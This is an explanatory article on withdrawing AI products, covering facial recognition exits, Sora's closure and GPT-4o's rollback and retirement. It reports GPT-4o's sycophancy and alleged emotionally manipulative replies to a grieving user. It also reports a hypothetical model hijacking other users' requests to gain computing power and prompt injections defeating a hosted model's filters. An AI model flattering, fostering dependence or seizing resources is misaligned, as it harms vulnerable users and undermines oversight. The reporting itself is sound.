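# Withdrawing hazardous AI products, and whether released AI capabilities can be taken back

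## What it means to withdraw an AI product, and what can be taken back

Withdrawing an AI product means its supplier stops making it available. Companies do this by choice, or because a regulator, a court or a deadline forces them to. Between 2019 and 2026 they withdrew or cut back facial recognition software, chatbots, an image editor and several large language models. How much a withdrawal achieves depends mostly on where the model runs. The maker can switch off a model for everybody within minutes if it runs only on the maker's servers, but copies that people have downloaded keep working whatever the maker does.

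A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model. The weights of a hosted model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, stay on servers that the provider controls, so every use passes through those servers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and alter, as Meta did with Llama 2.

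People mostly alter a model by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. Fine-tuning can add abilities or remove safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, such as trained refusals and filters on requests. The provider of a hosted model runs the filters and can tighten them quickly, but the person running an open-weight model decides whether to use filters at all.

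Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. Residual risk is the risk that remains after a withdrawal or some other measure has taken effect. Both depend on substitutes, meaning other products or models that give a user much the same capability. If a good substitute is easy to find, releasing a model adds little marginal risk, and the residual risk after withdrawing it is almost as high as the risk before.

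### Withdrawal, recall and their relatives

News reports tend to use "pulled", "recalled" and "shut down" interchangeably. The measures differ in what they do to people who already have the product:

- Withdrawal: the supplier stops making a product or model available.
- Recall: the supplier disables or gets back copies that users or customers already hold.
- Suspension: a withdrawal that the supplier intends as temporary, with access to return under certain conditions.
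- Restriction: the product stays on offer but loses a feature, a permitted use or a group of users.
- Retirement: the planned, permanent end of a model or product, usually with notice and a successor.
- Divestment: a company sells a hazardous business, or a stake in one, and the business continues under another owner.

European law distinguishes withdrawal from recall. Under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, a withdrawal is any step meant to "prevent an AI system in the supply chain being made available on the market". A recall is meant to achieve the "return to the provider or taking out of service or disabling the ..." of a system that deployers, the organisations using it, already have. Product safety law has long used the same terms for physical goods. A shop that takes a faulty toaster off its shelves withdraws it, and a manufacturer that asks buyers to send theirs back recalls it. The Act's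 definitions cover AI systems, and the European Commission has a separate power to call for the withdrawal of the general-purpose models inside them.

Withdrawing a hosted model also recalls it. Customers have an account or access key but never had a copy of the model, so when the provider stops answering requests, it ends both the supply and existing use. The publisher of a downloadable model can withdraw it by deleting the download page, but a recall would require every holder to erase the files, and the publisher seldom knows who the holders are. Redistribution, in which other people re-upload or repackage the model, can create new holders long after the original page is gone.

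### The deployment-corrections toolkit

A provider that still controls its model has many options short of switching it off. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set them out for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They start from the premise that testing before release will miss some dangers, and that users go on finding ways to make a released model more capable, for instance by connecting it to outside tools. A "deployment correction" is anything the developer then does to limit access to the model or to part of what it can do. They sort the corrections into five groups. The numbering is no ranking by severity, and they expect developers to combine measures from several groups, but the order does run roughly from light to heavy:

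1. User-based restrictions. The developer blocks particular people or groups, or keeps an allowlist of approved users. With an allowlist, an emergency service can retain access when everyone else loses it.
2. Limits on frequency. The developer caps the number of prompts in a given time, or the number of end users or of applications built on the model.
3. Restrictions on capabilities or features. The developer filters outputs that look like malware or viral genomes, shortens the stretch of text the model can take into account, stops customers from fine-tuning it, or trains it away from a dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues caution that training with human feedback steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying ability.
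4. Restrictions on uses. The developer forbids high-stakes applications, cuts the model off from web browsing and other tools, or offers narrower versions. A ban on certain applications works only if the developer knows who its customers are.
5. Shutdown. The developer takes the model off the market, cuts power to the machines that run it, destroys the model and its associated data, or bars its return until independent reviewers approve.

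O'Brien and colleagues adapted their four-stage process for using these tools from a guide to computer security incidents by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the preparation stage, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds that trigger a response, and agrees on fallbacks with customers who cannot tolerate an outage. One example of a threshold is evidence that someone is using the model to design a dangerous pathogen. The developer would then call an emergency meeting, keep the model available only to safety-critical customers, and move everyone else back to the previous generation.

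Monitoring means watching logs, repeating capability tests after release, and reading user complaints and press coverage. Staff learn to ignore alarms that go off too easily. Execution consists of containment, which limits the spread of harm, and remediation, which repairs the cause. Containment can be as simple as disabling one account, but it can also fail completely. Once a user has circulated a pathogen design, the developer can't retrieve it by changing the model. During recovery, the developer tests the repaired model with outside help, compensates customers where contracts require it, and reviews why nobody foresaw the incident.

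Much of the preparation concerns who may decide to withdraw a model. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, a model hijacks other users' requests at night to gain computing power. Unsatisfactory answers exceed a set limit, which automatically cuts off most customers. The security team then shuts the model down without approval from the chief executive, who is asleep, because a written plan allows it.

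The toolkit is a proposal, and the precedents for it are weak. O'Brien and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company pulled after 16 hours, and Meta's science model Galactica, which lasted three days. Neither was available long enough for other businesses to build on it, so the two cases show that a company can drop a new product fast but are little evidence about withdrawing a model that thousands of firms rely on. NIST now plans to adapt the security guide to AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants at the workshop behind that plan warned that failures of autonomous agents may unfold too fast for human responders to react.

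Companies also have reasons to leave the tools unused. Pulling a model breaks the applications that customers built on it, which damages the company's reputation. The company loses revenue during the outage, and customers who switch to a competitor may stay there. It may also face legal claims if the service contract did not reserve a right to cut access. A cautious firm that acts alone suffers this damage while a less cautious rival keeps selling. Firms may also see little point in pulling a model if they expect open models to reach the same capability soon. O'Brien and colleagues suggest contract clauses that permit corrections, service credits for customers, and perhaps a mutual insurance pool like those shipowners use, in which members share the loss when one of them has to pull a model. They concede that these problems will take significant work to solve.

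All of this assumes control over access. The paper acknowledges that the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for open models. Losing control of one model can also undermine control of another. In a second scenario, users of a leaked model devise prompt injections, inputs written to override a system's instructions, that defeat the filters on a competitor's hosted model. The competitor has to take down its own product, although its weights never left its servers.

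Some leverage over published models remains. Large-scale deployments mostly run on machines rented from cloud companies, and O'Brien and colleagues propose that those companies help detect harmful deployments and shut them down. This would not work for copies that people run on their own hardware.

### What outlasts a product

Official US guidance recommends planning for the end of an AI system. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of its risk management framework, calls for procedures for "decommissioning and phasing out AI systems safely", without increasing risks or making the organisation less trustworthy (Govern 1.7). Organisations adopt the framework voluntarily, so this is a recommendation, not a legal duty. NIST is revising the text.

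In the playbook that accompanies the framework, NIST advises against indiscriminate deletion. A regulator may require an organisation to keep records, and investigators may later need the model itself, so the organisation may store a retired model for a set period. This advice is in tension with destroying a model, which O'Brien and colleagues list as an option under shutdown. Destroying a model prevents it from leaking, but also prevents anyone from examining it afterwards to find out what went wrong.

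A developer can hardly withdraw a model after publishing its weights. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) adapt NIST's framework to large models. Under Govern 1.7, they note that developers who publish their weights, or lose them in a leak, "will in effect be unable to decommission" the systems that others build with those weights. Such developers can still close their own service, but that withdraws much less. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend staged release, even for developers who plan to publish the weights eventually.

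Weights are the most obvious thing to survive a withdrawal, and there are at least five others.

| What remains | Whether the maker can reach it |
|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | The maker can delete its own copies and bind partners by contract, but it cannot reach copies that strangers downloaded or stole. |
| Derived models | It can switch off fine-tuned versions on its own servers, and has no hold on versions that others built from published weights. |
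| User data | It can delete what it stores, unless the law obliges it to keep records, but not what users exported or posted elsewhere. |
| Published methods | It cannot take back a technique that other developers have already read about. |
| Trained staff | It cannot erase what its employees know, and they may take that knowledge to another employer. |
| Users' dependence | It can soften the loss with notice, a fallback or a successor, but it cannot switch the dependence off along with the product. |

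Methods and staff preserve a capability less directly than weights do, since rebuilding the model still requires data and computing power, but they can still be very valuable. Forristal recounts in *The AI graveyard* that Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in 2024 to license the technology of the chatbot company Character.AI and rehire its two founders, both former Google researchers. Character.AI continued to operate without them.

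Dependence is the only item in the table that can make the withdrawal itself harmful. Barrett and colleagues, drawing on NIST's guidance for generative AI, include users' "emotional entanglement" among the factors to consider before decommissioning a system. O'Brien and colleagues worry about business customers, and warn that an abrupt shutdown could cause deaths in certain industries. They expect the problem to worsen as more people adopt a model and use it for more sensitive purposes, so a developer that hesitates early will probably find the decision harder later.

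### Closures for commercial reasons

Many AI products close because they do not make money. Forristal cites an S&P Global Market Intelligence estimate that companies eventually abandon about 42% of their AI initiatives, for reasons that include weak demand, lack of funding and competition. Her examples include Relay, a workflow tool that shut down in August 2026 after larger platforms had built similar automation into their own products, and Figgs AI, a role-play service that became too expensive to keep free.

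OpenAI's Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI-generated videos, is harder to classify because it also posed a hazard. It went viral in the autumn of 2025, causing alarm in Hollywood and concern about deepfakes, according to AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would end both the app and the interface that let other software use the model.

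In its statement, reported in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), OpenAI cited focus and growing demand for computing power, and did not mention deepfakes. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, also blamed "a lack of compute" in remarks to CNBC quoted in The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership*.

A company under legal pressure has a motive to talk about computing power instead of harm, so these statements prove little by themselves, but outside reporting points the same way. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the videos cost OpenAI $15 million a day. The Decoder judges that the app's fall in the download charts probably decided the matter, and that copyright disputes and the difficulty of moderating content added pressure. Constantin (2026) ties Sora's end to addictive scrolling in the headline *Sam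 Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, but the article's own summary gives computing power as the reason.

On this evidence, Sora closed mainly for commercial reasons, and its closure does not indicate that OpenAI had judged the deepfake risk unacceptable. The closure also left complaints about harm unresolved. Alongside *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (Field, 2026), civil society groups criticized the lack of redress for people affected by the app's "reverberating" harms. The closure may not be permanent. The Decoder noticed that OpenAI changed "Sora" to "Sora app" in its farewell message soon after posting it, and The Information later published an article headlined *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*.

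## Facial recognition: companies that stopped selling, 2019 to 2026

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft gave ethical reasons for cutting back their facial recognition business in June 2020, whereas OpenAI gave commercial reasons for closing Sora. Within four days, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon barred police from using its software for a year, and Microsoft ruled out sales to US police departments. Meta announced in November 2021 that it would close the system that recognised people in Facebook photos. In 2022, Microsoft began to retire software that estimated people's emotions, age and gender.

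Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a set of numbers called a template. According to Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for its Face service, developers use templates in two ways. Verification compares two images to check whether they show the same person, as when a banking app matches a selfie to an identity card. Identification compares one image with a database, which is how police identify a suspect from a photograph. Facial analysis only estimates attributes such as age or gender, so it needs no template. Much of the argument over what the companies had promised concerned these distinctions.

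### Error rates by sex and skin tone

The best-known evidence against the products came from Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft. They tested how well three commercial systems classified faces by gender. The systems did somewhat worse on women than on men, and on darker faces than on lighter ones. The gaps widened when the researchers considered sex and skin tone together. IBM's software had an error rate of almost 35% for darker-skinned women and less than 1% for lighter-skinned men, according to Consumer Reports. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, gives rates of 34.5% and 0.8% for the same groups with Face++, another of the three systems.

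A follow-up audit, *Actionable Auditing*, included Amazon and judged companies by whether they had significantly reduced these gaps. *Saving Face* (2020), which retested several services, reported that Amazon and Microsoft had both released new versions in response to the audits and claimed improvements. Accuracy was still most often lowest for darker-skinned women and highest for lighter-skinned men. Clarifai, the only company in that test whose gender classification had not been publicly audited before, had notably larger gaps on that task. Public scrutiny probably improved the audited products, although a comparison with one previously unaudited company is weak evidence.

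Guessing gender is a different task from identification, where a mistake can make an innocent person a suspect. Government Technology reported that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) cited a NIST study on identification errors, which found that in the worst case the technology misidentified Black and Asian people 100 times as often as white people.

The error rates alone did not drive the companies out. Amazon and Microsoft had responded to the audits by improving their products and kept selling them. Then, in 2020, police killed George Floyd and protests followed. IBM's letter to Congress referred to the deaths of Floyd, Ahmaud Arbery and Breonna Taylor. It cited no error rates, but it asked for audited bias testing of AI that police use.

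### The promises of June 2020

In a letter to five members of Congress dated 8 June, IBM (2020) announced that it "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". It also opposed the use of any vendor's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. IBM did not define "general purpose", and it called for a national dialogue on whether police should use facial recognition at all. Peters (2020), in *IBM will no longer develop facial recognition technology*, reported for The Verge that the company would also stop development and research, but the letter contains no commitment to do so.

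Amazon followed on 10 June with *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, a statement about the image analysis service it sells through its cloud business. Amazon hoped that a year would give Congress time to pass suitable rules. The statement made an exception for organisations such as Thorn and Marinus Analytics, which use the service to find missing children and rescue victims of human trafficking. The moratorium only suspended police use, and all other customers kept access.

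Within weeks of announcing the moratorium, Amazon narrowed it in writing. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* compared archived copies of Rekognition's terms of service. A copy from 24 June did not mention the moratorium. Copies from 26 June onwards limited it to criminal investigations, a limit Amazon had left out of its announcement. In its 2022 proxy statement to shareholders, Amazon described a ban on police departments using the face comparison feature in connection with criminal investigations. That wording allows police to use Rekognition's other features, and to use face comparison for other purposes. It is also unclear whether the ban covers agencies that are not police departments.

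Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced on 11 June that the company would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until a national law "grounded in human rights" governed it. He acknowledged that Microsoft had no such customers at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). The promise therefore ruled out future sales but did not withdraw the technology from any police department. An internal committee continued to decide which other customers were acceptable, using criteria that Microsoft kept private.

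### Deleted templates and retired features

Meta's closure affected far more people, because more than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in to face recognition. It suggested whom to tag and alerted people when they appeared in someone else's photo. In *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, Pesenti (2021) announced that Meta would remove these features over the following weeks and delete more than a billion people's face recognition templates. He cited growing public concern and the lack of clear rules from regulators. Meta also had legal reasons for caution, because the closure followed a $650 million settlement, according to the headline of JURIST's *Facebook shuts down facial recognition program following $650M settlement* (2021).

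The closure made Facebook's automatic image descriptions less useful to blind and visually impaired users. The descriptions had named people in about 4% of photos, but afterwards they could only say how many people were shown. Pesenti acknowledged that this was a difficult trade-off.

Meta kept the option of using face recognition to unlock accounts and devices and to verify identity in financial products. It also kept DeepFace, the recognition software it had developed, as JURIST reported. Software makes templates from photographs, so a company that still has the software and the photographs can make new templates. Deletion protected users against a leak or misuse of the stored templates, but left the capability in place. Regulators have ordered some other companies, such as the photo app Everalbum, to delete their models as well. The closure also did not bind every Meta product. The company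 confirmed to Gizmodo that it applied to Facebook's own system, which left room for others on Instagram and elsewhere, according to AI Business' *Facebook to shut down primary facial recognition system*.

Microsoft retired its facial analysis tools in a more orderly way in 2022. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, new customers lost access on 21 June 2022 to tools that inferred emotional state, gender, age, smile, hair, facial hair and makeup. Existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them. Microsoft explained that researchers do not agree on what an emotion is, and that facial expressions do not reliably show what people feel across regions and groups. It also warned that customers could use such inferences to discriminate or to deny people services.

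Microsoft's change ended general sales of the gender classification that Gender Shades had tested. The company kept the retired capabilities for controlled accessibility uses, such as its app Seeing AI. Customers could still use its tools for locating a face or detecting glasses and blur, and did not have to apply for access.

Microsoft now required customers who wanted facial recognition itself to apply, describe their intended use and wait for approval. Existing customers had a year to do the same or lose access. O'Brien and colleagues had warned that a ban on particular uses depends on knowing who the customers are, and the applications gave Microsoft that information. Microsoft could enforce the requirement because it hosts the service.

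### What the companies sell now

IBM was the first of these companies to return to facial recognition, in Britain. Soon after the June 2020 letter, it signed a £7 million contract for a national police data service, according to Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database*. IBM supplied the platform and interface that officers would use to search, while the matching algorithm belonged to the existing Police National Database.

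A larger contract followed in 2023, under which IBM would build a £54.7 million biometrics platform for the Home Office, the British interior ministry (Wilding, *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*). The platform was to handle fingerprints first, then facial recognition for immigration, and finally facial matching for law enforcement. The Home Office's award notice, *Biometric Matcher Platform and associated Services* (2023), lists the contract's end date as 27 June 2028.

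IBM denied breaking its word. A spokesman told Wilding that the company still offered no general-purpose facial recognition, and that the platform could not take in video, which is normally needed to scan faces in a crowd. Campaigners at Amnesty International and Black Lives Matter UK rejected this defence. IBM has a case on the wording of the 2020 letter, since a system built for one government department is arguably not general purpose. But the case is weaker because in September 2020 IBM described one-to-many matching, which the Home Office platform performs, as the type "most likely to be used for mass surveillance, racial profiling". According to TechSpot, the web post containing the letter disappeared from IBM's site, apparently in early 2022.

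In May 2021 Amazon extended its moratorium on police use of its facial recognition software "until further notice" (Reuters, *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*, 2021), and in 2023 it told Wilding that the moratorium remained in force. In January 2024 the news site FedScoop found Amazon's Rekognition software in the US Justice Department's list of AI uses. The FBI was adapting it to search images for nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information". The list did not mention facial recognition, and Amazon told Computer Weekly that nothing in it indicated a breach of the moratorium.

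Computer Weekly asked whether the moratorium covered federal agencies, and whether Amazon had blocked the FBI from using Rekognition's face functions. Each Rekognition function needs its own permission, so a customer can have object detection without face detection. Amazon's published reply answered neither question, and the FBI declined to comment.

Charles Forrest, a former Amazon employee, alleges in a British lawsuit that the company sold Rekognition to UK law enforcement. Amazon said in 2024 that it had kept the moratorium worldwide and did not let police use face comparison, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*. Rekognition remains on sale. AWS closed its streaming video and bulk image analysis features to new customers on 30 April 2026, but accounts that had used them in the previous 12 months kept access, according to AWS's *Amazon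 Rekognition feature availability changes*. Amazon did not present the change as a policing measure.

Microsoft has kept the clearest restrictions. As of June 2026 it still prohibited use of its Face service by or for state and local police in the United States, and customers had to accept that condition when they set up the service. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* also bans police worldwide from using live facial recognition on body cameras or dashboard cameras to identify people in uncontrolled settings. Outside the US police ban, Microsoft lets officials use facial recognition to help prosecute or defend an adult suspect whom police have already caught, to find missing people, or to respond to an emergency that threatens someone's life.

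### Whether police used it less

Police lost less access to facial recognition from these exits than one might think from the headlines. Microsoft had no US police customers for the technology, and IBM soon worked on police systems abroad. Amazon's moratorium was the most likely to end existing police use, but it covered only one use of one feature.

Police could also still get facial recognition from a less scrupulous supplier after the exits. Clearview AI built its database by scraping photographs from social media against users' wishes, and authorities in Canada found its software illegal and demanded that it delete citizens' data. Seven months after the exits, Miami's police department used Clearview's software to help the FBI trace people who had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol of 6 January 2021 (AI Business, 2021). The search produced 13 potential matches. This does not show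 that Miami had switched from Amazon to Clearview, or that Clearview gained any customers because of the moratorium.

In Britain, South Wales Police paused its use of facial recognition after the Court of Appeal ruled against the force in August 2020, then resumed, as Wilding recounts. British police forces had also been searching the national passport database with facial recognition since at least 2019. They did so more than 300 times in the first nine months of 2023, with a steep rise late in that period, according to Liberty Investigates' *Police secretly conducting facial recognition searches of passport database*. These figures suggest that police demand persisted regardless of what a few suppliers decided, but they do not measure the effect of the American companies' exits in the United States, where the companies had mainly aimed their promises.

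### Leaving the market to less careful sellers

Smith made the best-known argument against relying on exits in the interview where he announced Microsoft's exit. He argued that if all the responsible companies leave the market to less scrupulous ones, the country and its Black citizens will be no better served, so Congress has to act. His argument assumes that a careful seller makes police use safer. The audits support this a little, because companies under public scrutiny released improved versions.

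Critics such as the ACLU would dispute the assumption. The ACLU welcomed Amazon's extension but wanted the law to end police use entirely, whichever company was selling. It objected that the technology had already led to false arrests of Black men and that it fuelled excessive policing of Black and Brown communities. Better accuracy would reduce the false arrests but not the excessive policing, which it might make more efficient. Anyone persuaded by the second objection would therefore see little benefit in a more careful seller.

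The case for the exits rests on their indirect effects. When famous companies refuse to sell a product, they signal to other firms and the public that it is suspect, and a pause gives legislators time to act before the technology becomes routine. Some observers expected quick results. The Next Web's *Microsoft's pause on facial recognition sales could speed up federal rules* (2020) suggested this in its headline, and MIT Technology Review's *We could see federal regulation on face recognition* (May 2021) said that rules might arrive within a week. One bill then before Congress would probably have blocked police use of Clearview, but neither of the two that AI Business examined would have stopped police from using Rekognition if Amazon had sold it to them.

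Hopes for legislation have mostly been disappointed. Microsoft promised to keep its police ban until strong national regulation existed, and the ban was still in force six years later, so Microsoft evidently does not think Congress has met that condition. The effect on norms seems better. Microsoft has voluntarily added further restrictions, and Amazon extended its one-year pause indefinitely. However, IBM's return shows how easily a company can work around a loosely worded promise.

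On balance, the evidence supports Smith's conclusion that voluntary exits cannot replace a law. It supports his prediction about the market less strongly. Clearview was available to supply police, but nobody has shown that it gained customers because of the exits.

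## GPT-4o: rolled back, replaced, restored and retired

Microsoft gave existing customers a year to stop using its facial analysis tools, but most ChatGPT users had no notice when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4o, a hosted model launched in May 2024, had been the default for most ChatGPT users. Between April 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI reversed an update to it, removed it, restored it for paying users and removed it again.

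These changes were technically easy because OpenAI hosted the model, but users made them difficult. Some had come to depend on GPT-4o and protested when they lost it, while several families blamed the model for the deaths of relatives.

### The rollback of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that single-mindedly pursues human approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

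OpenAI traced the problem to training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, the developer's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", and for this update OpenAI added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

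OpenAI reversed the update in two steps. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. This was quick because it did not alter the model's weights. On Monday the company began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

A rollback is possible because each update produces a new set of weights and the developer still has the old set. The developer loads the old weights onto its servers and directs users' requests to them, without retraining anything.

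In O'Brien and colleagues' terms, the rollback contained the harm but did not repair it. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, and the rollback could not undo their past conversations or anything they had done on the model's bad advice. The flattering replies also stayed in users' chat histories. A language model reads the earlier part of a conversation before it answers, so those replies could still influence the restored version when a user continued an old chat.

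### What the tests missed

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a launch measured it. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

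The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault because it relied on signals such as thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences, and a flattering model would probably score well on those. The feedback buttons had already introduced much the same bias into training, so the test was likely to repeat the error.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let concerns about a model's personality block its launch, and to announce even subtle updates. Five weeks later it reversed another update, to the smaller model o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it. This time automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

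### Replaced and restored in August 2025

OpenAI began releasing GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Consumers lost access to GPT-4o and several other models as soon as they received GPT-5, according to release notes quoted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025). Their old conversations opened in GPT-5. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more* reports that enterprise and education customers kept the older models for 60 days. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, which connects other software to OpenAI's models.

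Many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. On 8 August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Plus subscribers would get the model back. By 12 August it was available by default to all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever withdrew it again. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports that Altman conceded the company had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people.

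OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying users, and did so in response to demand rather than new evidence that it was safe. Shortly before the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI had admitted, in a post that Willison quotes, that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency".

### Retirement from ChatGPT and from the API

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It said that newer models now had the warmth and creative abilities people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI gave no absolute number, but 0.1% of the 700 million weekly users that Willison mentions for August 2025 would be 700,000 people. Only paying users could choose GPT-4o, so the share among them was probably higher.

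Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in Custom GPTs, the tailored chatbots customers build within ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

Developers had much longer. The API offers dated versions of a model, called snapshots, and OpenAI retired these one at a time. The table combines the ChatGPT dates with those in OpenAI's *Deprecations* and a later edition of that page.

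| Shutdown date | What OpenAI shut down or planned to shut down | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-4o for most ChatGPT users (restored to paying users within days) | None |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, apart from Custom GPTs for organisations | 15 days |
| 17 February 2026 | The API version called chatgpt-4o-latest | 3 months |
| 23 October 2026 | The first API snapshot, from May 2024 | 6 months |
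| 14 January 2027 | The two remaining snapshots, from August and November 2024 | 3 months |

OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster timeline. The notice in the last row is shorter than that, and OpenAI gives no reason on the page. A developer complained about this on OpenAI's developer forum in October 2026. OpenAI seems to have given ChatGPT users more notice after GPT-4o. In May 2026, it gave them 30 days' warning for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' for o3.

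### The case against GPT-4o

Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire "Reckless" Model Linked to Deaths* that plaintiffs had brought nearly a dozen lawsuits over GPT-4o by January 2026. The plaintiffs allege that the model drew trusting users into delusions, mania and suicidal thinking, and that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety. One suit concerns Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 after using ChatGPT intensively. In another, the plaintiffs allege that GPT-4o pushed a 56-year-old man to kill his mother and then himself.

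OpenAI has acknowledged that the April update reinforced negative emotions, and that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise delusion and dependency. These admissions make the plaintiffs' account more plausible but do not establish that the model caused any particular death. People in crisis may use a chatbot heavily because they are already unwell, and it is difficult to separate that from any harm the chatbot did in one person's history.

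The lawsuit over the death of Austin Gordon, aged 40, is relevant to the withdrawal itself. According to Harrison Dupré, Gordon had become deeply attached to GPT-4o and stopped using ChatGPT for several days when GPT-5 replaced it. After the restoration, he told the chatbot he felt he had "lost something". In transcripts included in the lawsuit, GPT-4o replied that it had "felt the break" too, and that GPT-5 did not love him the way it did. Gordon later killed himself, after the model had written what his family calls a "suicide lullaby". These conversations took place months after the April update was rolled back. If the family's account is right, the rollback did not remove the hazard, and the restoration in August exposed a vulnerable man to it again.

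OpenAI probably did not retire GPT-4o because of this hazard. Its announcement did not mention the lawsuits, though a company defending itself in court has good reason not to call its product dangerous. It also retired several other models from ChatGPT on the same day, and it planned to keep some GPT-4o snapshots in the API for another 11 months. If OpenAI had privately concluded that GPT-4o was dangerous, it would probably have closed the API sooner.

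OpenAI's legal trouble continued after it retired GPT-4o. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight US states sued the company on 14 October 2026 and that private plaintiffs filed five more complaints that week. Many of the states' accusations resemble those Meta had recently settled over teenagers' use of social media.

### The case for keeping it

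Users protested for different reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the backlash. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something like one, and 6% combined such attachment with practical dependence. Other users had spent a lot of time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around it, and one called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". Users also objected to losing the choice of model.

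*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a much larger collection of roughly 57,000 posts by theme. Users' experiences with GPT-4o and their views of OpenAI's response made up 30% of the posts. Another theme was the transition itself, including the length of notice, the pace of retirement and whether the replacements were ready. A company could address those complaints without keeping the old model forever.

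After GPT-4o's final removal, users described the loss in more personal terms. Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown* quotes one user who credited the model with a "renewed will to live" and another who compared its removal to losing a friend. Such testimony is sincere, but it can't settle whether GPT-4o did people good overall, because people it harmed may not have noticed and those who died can't give their accounts.

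Some critics treat the protest as evidence of the hazard. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, a critic named Terre argues that the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. This may well be true of some users, including Gordon if the lawsuit is accurate. But protest alone does not show that a product is hazardous, because people also protest when a company discontinues something that is simply good. The argument also fits poorly with the posts about creative work and broken workflows.

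Terre's argument is more useful for deciding when to withdraw a model. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), an exploratory study of first reactions in different languages, suggests that regulators have limited time to control such a model before many users become attached to it. Withdrawing it later provokes more resistance and probably hurts more people.

Users called GPT-4o's successors cold and robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared the psychological safety of several generations of GPT models to test such claims, and according to its title, empathy had not declined. If so, a successor can match the old model on a measured quality and still feel like a loss to someone used to the old one.

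### Replika and the effects of sudden removal

The closest precedent is Replika, an app in which people talk to an AI companion. About half of its users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. In 2023 the company tightened age checks and removed erotic roleplay for adults as well as minors. Companions that had previously answered sexual messages in kind now replied "let's change the subject". Character.AI later excluded only minors from its companion chatbots.

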